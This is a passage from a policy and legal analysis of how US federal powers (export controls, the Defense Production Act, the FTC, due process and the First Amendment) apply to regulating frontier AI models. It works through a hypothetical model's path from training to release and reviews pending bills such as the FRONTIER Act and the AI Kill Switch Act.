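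**Weights as a product for making speech.** Even if a developer conceded that weights are a machine, it would still have a strong argument, because people use the machine to write. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, although neither is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, even if it isn't quite what the person intended. They add that the First Amendment protects people who want to receive information.

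Developers would also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer that trains its model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain tone is arguably doing something similar. However, the Court expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI system. Answers that a developer neither planned nor predicted are closer to her example.

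Lower courts have been cautious. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

The government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. It then applied a fairly lenient test because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to anything users said. A developer could answer that its model has no foreign owner, that Congress has passed no such law about it, and that officials often do object to a model's output.

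Developers' most promising argument seems to be that weights are a product for making speech. A judge could accept it without believing that anyone reads the weights themselves, and it explains why shutting down a chatbot is different from shutting down a machine tool. The argument is weakest for systems that mainly take actions, such as an AI agent that searches networks for weaknesses and exploits them.

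### How the answer changes the test

A judge's view of the weights, and of the government's reason for regulating them, determines how much the government has to prove.

| How the judge sees the rule | Test | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts no speech | Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate goal |
| It restricts speech because of what a model does | Intermediate scrutiny | An important goal, real harms, and little more restriction of speech than necessary |
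| It restricts speech because of what a model says | Strict scrutiny | A compelling goal and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
| It requires a license before speech | One of the two tests above, plus limits on the licensing process | Clear criteria and, in many cases, special safeguards |
| It forbids a particular publication in advance | Prior restraint at its strictest | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

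The threshold affects which level of scrutiny applies. A rule covering every model trained with more than 10^26 operations doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, so it would probably face intermediate scrutiny. But it would be harder to justify under that standard because it would also restrict many harmless models. A rule covering only models that can provide instructions for making nerve agents would be much more precise, but a judge could apply strict scrutiny because officials would be regulating particular information. A rule covering models that can break into computers is the easiest to defend, since it is precise and concerns what the model does.

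The government can win even under a demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government's judgment of the danger and upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. But the ban applied to people working with known terrorists, and the Court warned that it might not uphold a restriction on independent speech. The case would therefore help officials more in stopping a developer from serving a terrorist group than in stopping it from releasing a model to the public.

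### What a license for speech must include

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a theater owner who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court listed three safeguards for such a licensing system. The censor has to decide within a short, fixed time. A court has to be able to review the decision promptly. To stop a film, the censor has to go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect it.

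These rules don't apply in full to every permit. The Court has divided over whether the government must always start the lawsuit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a city doesn't need *Freedman*'s safeguards to require permits for large events in parks, though such a permit system still needs definite criteria and effective court review. The government would compare a model license to a park permit if the license depended only on computing power. The comparison would be weaker if officials examined a model's answers before deciding whether to license it.

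An EAR license for weights would have several of the defects that Fletcher found in 1999. BIS still has 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, and ECRA still excludes most review under the APA. If a judge decided that the weights were speech, the export rule could fail despite its strong basis in ECRA. BIS could reduce that risk by writing a model license to follow these rules:

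- Publish the tests a model must pass, and refuse a license only for failing them. BIS can keep the exact test questions secret.
- Decide within 30 days, with no extension for referral to the President. If BIS misses the deadline, the developer may release the model.
- Give the developer written reasons for a refusal, including the test results.
- Ask a court to confirm the refusal within 14 days, and accept the burden of proof.
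- Let the refusal expire 60 days after that filing unless the judge has upheld it.
- Leave papers, lectures and criticism unrestricted, and lift the restriction if an equally capable model becomes freely available.

The last two time limits come from *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971). The Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start a case after seizing allegedly obscene imports, and the trial court 60 days to decide it. Under the proposed rules, a developer that applied on March 1 would hear from BIS by March 31. BIS would have to sue by April 14, and the judge would have to rule by June 13, 104 days after the application.

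BIS can set deadlines for itself by regulation but not for a judge, so its refusal should expire automatically if the court doesn't rule in time. If the government feared that this would allow the release of a dangerous model, it could ask the judge for a temporary injunction, as it did against *The Progressive*.

### Open publication, closed weights and paid access

A developer that publishes its model's weights has the strongest speech claim because it is addressing the public, as Bernstein wanted to do. Researchers who want to study the model can also assert their own right to receive it. BIS now avoids most of this conflict because the EAR exclude published software. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, that exclusion codifies First Amendment values. The government's interest is also strongest when weights are published, because no later order can recover the copies.

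The free speech claim is much weaker for closed weights. A developer that copies them to its own data center in Japan isn't communicating with anyone. Selling them to a single company looks more like selling a machine than publishing a book, though a private message can also be speech. A license requirement for these transfers would therefore be the easiest to defend, especially if BIS let the developer's engineers keep discussing their research with foreign colleagues.

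Paid access falls between the two. The developer doesn't release the weights, so it has to base its claim on the model's answers and the customers who want them. A rule that makes a developer switch off a general-purpose model also stops lawyers, students and journalists from using it for lawful work. Customers could turn to another model, but Fletcher thought that the existence of other ways to express an idea doesn't excuse a licensing system that censors one of them. A requirement to block specific dangerous answers would restrict far less speech, but it would more clearly be based on content.

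The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American developer still has its own right to speak to foreign customers. As Fletcher and colleagues noted, the government couldn't defend the encryption rules by arguing that they only cut Bernstein off from a foreign audience.

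None of this affects the separate protection for a developer that criticizes the government. Judge Lin based her retaliation ruling for Anthropic on that protection, so she didn't need to decide whether a model is speech.

### Required reports as compelled speech

A reporting duty doesn't stop anyone from publishing, so *Freedman* doesn't apply. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are most lenient when a business has to disclose plain facts about its products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a company to include factual, uncontroversial information in its advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. *Zauderer* fits imperfectly because a confidential report to BIS isn't advertising, but its distinction between facts and opinions is useful.

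Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show the First Amendment risk of mandatory reporting. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give those assessments to the state on request. California argued that the assessments were confidential, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government sees the compelled speech.

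The number of operations in a training run, the location of a cluster and the security measures around the weights are facts about a company's business. The 2024 proposal under the DPA asked mainly for such facts, including the results of tests the developer had already run. A duty to hand over those results is fairly safe from a free speech challenge, because the developer doesn't have to express a view about them.

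A question such as "How might your model harm public debate?" is much riskier, because the developer would have to give an opinion on a political subject and might change its model to avoid an awkward answer. BIS could instead ask for test scores on hacking or weapons tasks and have its own staff judge the danger. Keeping the reports confidential would still help, because the company wouldn't have to repeat the government's message to its customers.

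### When a developer is owed a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". A developer first has to show that it has a protected interest, which requires more than a hope of making money. Unpublished weights probably qualify as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a company can have a property interest in its trade secrets.

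Owning a model's weights doesn't include a right to sell them abroad. In *Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court said nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A developer would have a better claim against an order to delete its model or stop running it for American customers.

A developer usually has no protected interest in getting its first license if officials have broad discretion to refuse, but it does have a protected interest in keeping a license that officials may revoke only for stated reasons. Mark and Scher think due process would be a negligible obstacle to licensing, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A new system would also need a rule for models already on sale, because their developers, unlike new applicants, already have customers and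 contracts.

How much process the government owes also depends on whether it acts by general rule or individual order. Under *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Constitution doesn't require an individual hearing for everyone affected by a general rule. A public control on all weights above a threshold therefore wouldn't require a hearing for each developer, but a letter that singles out one company's model is much more likely to require one.

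For an individual order, courts use the due process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra procedures against the government's interest. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) applied this test in a national security case. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond, but that it had no right to see classified evidence.

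A developer facing a model restriction could ask for the same things. The test results would be especially valuable because they might let the developer show that the testers had used a version without safeguards or that a simple fix would solve the problem. A telephone call asking the company to withdraw the model would give it some warning, but no reliable record of what it had to answer.

Due process also requires fair notice of what the law forbids. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against broadcasters because the broadcasters had no fair warning that a brief expletive or moment of nudity could break the agency's rules. The classified threshold in President Trump's June 2026 order would raise this problem if officials attached a penalty to it without first telling each developer whether its model was covered.

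### Acting first in an emergency

The government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close mines that threatened public safety or the environment. The law set criteria for closing a mine and gave officials five days to answer a company's request for temporary relief. But in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court ruled for a racehorse trainer whose license New York had suspended after a drug test on one of his horses. The state could suspend him without a hearing, but it had to offer a prompt one afterward.

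Anthropic received no hearing before the June 2026 letter restricted its two models. Commerce could defend skipping the hearing if it had good evidence that someone was about to use the models in a serious attack. It would have more trouble defending a long restriction with no specific reasons and no later hearing, and urgency would become a weaker justification the longer the restriction lasted.

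A safer emergency order would include written reasons and expire after 14 days. The developer would get a hearing within five days, before an official who hadn't taken part in the original decision. Officials could renew the order only after that hearing and with current evidence that the danger remained. If the order also stopped the developer from publishing weights, the government should go to court within the same 14 days, because a hearing inside the agency wouldn't satisfy *Freedman*.

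## Applying the powers to one model from training to release

Suppose a company in Texas plans to train Cedar, an invented closed model, with 5 × 10^26 operations. The company owns its chips, employs some engineers on work visas and sells an older model to the Department of War. It has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. The run takes about 145 days on about 101,000 H100 chips at 40% utilization.

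It is early December 2026 and the DPA is still in force. The company obeys the law but volunteers nothing.

### Cedar from plan to release

**Planning.** No federal rule requires the company to announce a training run. BIS could send it a survey under section 705 of the DPA and have answers in 30 days. By then, a run that began the same day would be a fifth complete. The FTC could ask many of the same questions under section 6(b), even if the DPA lapsed. Stopping the planned run would be much harder. Because the company already has its chips, officials would have to allocate its data centers under Title I of the DPA, which requires findings about supply that they probably couldn't make.

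**Training.** If BIS has evidence that a foreign intelligence service might get the technology, it can also send an is-informed letter that requires a license before the company's foreign engineers see Cedar's weights. The letter would take effect the same day, but it would only slow the run, because citizens and permanent residents could keep working. If they were the company's only employees, the letter would have no effect.

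**Internal use.** After training, the staff use Cedar to write software and help design its successor. The government has the same two tools, a survey and a letter about foreign staff. The FTC's consumer protection powers don't help yet because Cedar has no consumers, and the Department of War's contract covers only the older model. This stage can last for months, and it matters more as models improve. The Associated Press reports that frontier systems now do more of their developers' work on their own, and that their reasoning is less transparent.

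**Sale to Americans.** Before launch, the company can offer Cedar for voluntary review. If the results worry officials, they can ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, or the FTC can sue. A letter about foreign users, like the one that took Fable 5 offline, wouldn't stop these sales if the company checks its customers' nationality. HSF Kramer report that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality.

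**Sale abroad.** The government can cut off foreign customers within hours by letter, though the company would have a good argument that using the model to answer their questions doesn't export it. An order under IEEPA would take longer unless an existing emergency covered the threat, and the company could invoke the exemption for informational materials.

**Transfer of weights.** Copying Cedar to the company's own data center in Malaysia is the clearest export in the case. But BIS removed the control on weights in November, so no standing rule specifically requires a license for the copy. BIS could require one by letter, but only if it learned of the transfer in time. Monthly reports on chips bound for Malaysia would show that the data center was growing, but not which models it held.

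**Open publication.** If the company decides to post the weights, the government has to act before the upload. BIS could narrow the exclusion for published software, or the Justice Department could ask a judge for an injunction if tests showed that Cedar helps people build a particular kind of weapon. The company would have its strongest free speech claim against either step.

| Stage | What the government can learn | What it can stop | Speed of stopping it | Legal risk |
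|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planned runs and clusters, by DPA survey or FTC order | Perhaps use of the data centers, under DPA Title I | Weeks | High |
| Training | Progress of the run and security of the weights, by DPA survey | Foreign engineers' access, by BIS letter | Hours | Moderate |
| Internal use | Test results and who holds the weights, by DPA survey | Foreign employees' access, by BIS letter | Hours | Moderate |
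| Sale to Americans | Capabilities, by voluntary review | Delivery to agencies, by contract; other sales, under the FTC Act | Days for a delivery; weeks for an injunction | Low for a delivery or false claims; high for an unsafe release |
| Sale abroad | Customers and security checks, by DPA survey | Foreign access, by BIS letter or IEEPA order | Hours for a letter; days for an order | High for a letter; moderate for an order |
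| Transfer of weights | Chip shipments, from monthly reports | The transfer, by BIS letter or a temporary control-list entry | Hours for a letter; weeks for an entry | Low to moderate |
| Open publication | The release itself, once it happens | The upload, by a new export rule or an injunction | Days or weeks | High |

The government could therefore learn about Cedar at almost every stage with little legal risk, but it would have to request the information. Its power to stop the model is strongest when the weights cross a border, by which time the company has finished training the model and may have used it internally for months.

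### Changing one fact at a time

Without a federal contract, the Department of War cannot set terms for Cedar, and officials cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. The surveys, letters and lawsuits remain available, so the change matters less than it might seem.

**Rented foreign computing power.** Suppose the company trains Cedar on chips that it rents from a Malaysian operator. Title I would not apply, because the President can't allocate a data center in Malaysia. The November rule on remote access wouldn't apply either, since it covers tenants from China and other restricted countries. BIS would also find it harder to claim jurisdiction over the finished weights. It no longer has a special rule for weights made abroad with controlled chips, so it would have to show that Cedar is of US origin or contains more than a minimal share of US content.

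But because the rental is a transaction with a foreign company, IEEPA might cover the training run itself. If the President declared an emergency over foreign theft of American models, he could require a license for the rental. BIS could also require a license for controlled code and technical data that the developer sends from Texas. A developer that moves abroad to avoid supervision could therefore be more exposed to licensing than one that stays home.

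**Open weights.** If the company publishes Cedar as soon as training ends, only the first two rows and the last row of the table apply. After the upload, BIS can no longer use the EAR to control access to the weights by foreign engineers or anyone else. The FTC could still sue the company over its claims about Cedar, and the rules against Americans assisting foreign weapons programs would still apply.

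### What the pending bills would add

Domestic training and internal use are the largest gaps. The main House proposal for closing them is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would include Cedar's developer.

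The bill would forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a license because the statement lists only the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it. The statement doesn't cover models or training runs, so the government wouldn't learn about Cedar from the register. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a very small sum for this company.

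Officials would learn more from other provisions. The company would send Commerce a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by Commerce, and give it access to company records and staff. The assessor would have to report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermined an earlier finding. Cedar's 145-day run could still start and finish between two reports.

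The most important addition, in section 8, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several specified ways. No existing law gives the government such a clear power to stop a domestic training run.

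A provisional order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the company, and could last 45 days. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would bear the burden of proof. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring ten years in prison.

This power lets the Secretary stop a model but doesn't create a licensing system, because the company could train and release Cedar without approval until the Secretary intervened. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An order that stopped the company from publishing weights would also have a legal weakness, because courts could not review an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until a final one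 replaced it. That delay is hard to reconcile with the prompt review that the Supreme Court has required when officials license speech.

The bill would also take some powers away. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce couldn't use an export letter for that purpose. Commerce could still send a letter citing concern about a foreign intelligence service, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

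The second bill is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but only after an incident, such as a loss of control, that happened outside structured testing. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

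To be covered, a system must be trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. Cedar's run would cost about $700 million at an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, well above that threshold. The company must also have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to each system separately, Cedar would be exempt at launch because it would have earned nothing the year before.

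Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. It therefore probably wouldn't cover the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed that breach two days before the bill's introduction. The government could argue that a company covered because of an older product must also control its unreleased models, but the bill's text doesn't clearly support that. For Cedar, the bill would add little during training or internal use.

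Neither bill could recall published weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the company and people who knowingly help it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded Cedar. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI draft would require government testing before internal deployment. Both come closer to true licensing. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a more sweeping outline, would require AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that it would also require tests of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release.

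### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed none of these. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The FRONTIER Act is in the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that doesn't pass by January 3 must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

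Trahan is already rewriting her proposal. The outline she released on November 19 would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which addresses part of Fathom's criticism. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, which would cover one of the most important internal uses. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

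The election helps such bills less than the size of the Democratic majorities suggests. Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. To override a veto, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

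### What the states already require

State laws fill part of the tracking gap. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires incident reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. California might therefore learn something about Cedar before any federal agency did, although a Texas company could dispute the state's power over a model that nobody in California used.

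New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that developers have had to register since November. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards. If Cedar's run began in early December 2026, it would end in late April 2027, well before the first audit.

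None of these duties requires the company to wait for approval, and the reports go to state officials rather than BIS. The duties may not last, because President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws in all three states. The ban has no delayed start, but the federal duties to register and publish a framework would begin a year after enactment. If courts applied the ban to existing state laws, state and federal governments together could know less about Cedar during that year than they do now.

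Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected more broadly to the June discussion draft that preceded the bill. He called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws. Trahan's November outline would leave stronger state laws in force.

### Whether the agencies could do the work

Different parts of the government hold the legal powers and the technical expertise. BIS can require a license for Cedar, but it leaves assessing models to CAISSI, Commerce's testing center.

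The center averaged about two evaluations a month from its first agreements with developers to May 2026. That may be enough to test each major release once, but probably not to check new versions, internal models and corrected safeguards as well. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Congress has never formally authorized the center. The June draft would have authorized both the center and funding of $100 million a year for three years, ten times the center's reported budget, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

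The controls on Anthropic were imposed and lifted by letter, so BIS has no track record with ordinary license applications for frontier models. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide or refer a case, which is 62% of Cedar's training time. If the company updated Cedar every two months and BIS treated each update as a new item, each new version would arrive before the decision on the previous one was due.

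Enforcement can take even longer. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, for suspected chip smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add the company to its list of restricted buyers until November 23, 2026. A company can copy model weights over a network, without the physical shipment that chips require.

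New legislation would also cause delays. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and assessors, but the comment period it requires and the usual White House reviews alone can take longer. The bill would shift much of the testing to private assessors, but they would have to be independent of the AI industry and still know enough to judge its best models. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether there are enough qualified assessors.

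### Signs that the regime is failing

Officials could use every power lawfully and still run a poor system. These are some of the signs to look for:

- Developers can't tell what they must do to pass. The August review framework remains unpublished, so Cedar's developer would have to ask officials which rules applied.
- Rivals with similar test results get different treatment, and nobody explains why. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks in June, while OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 in limited release for 12 days. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the risks justified the difference.
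- Companies keep their best models in-house for longer, or move training to places where officials have fewer powers.
- Several new models finish just below 10^26 operations but perform as well as models above it.
- "Voluntary" reviews run past 30 days, or temporary restrictions continue without new evidence.
- Officials settle cases by telephone, and no application ever produces a written decision that another company could cite.
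- Agencies learn about serious incidents from victims or journalists, even though a developer had already reported them to a state.

The Center for American Progress proposes requiring disclosure and court review whenever a President restricts a model, no matter which law he uses, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override him. Disclosure would expose most of the problems on this list, but not a company's decision to keep a model in-house. Officials would need regular reports on internal use to detect that.
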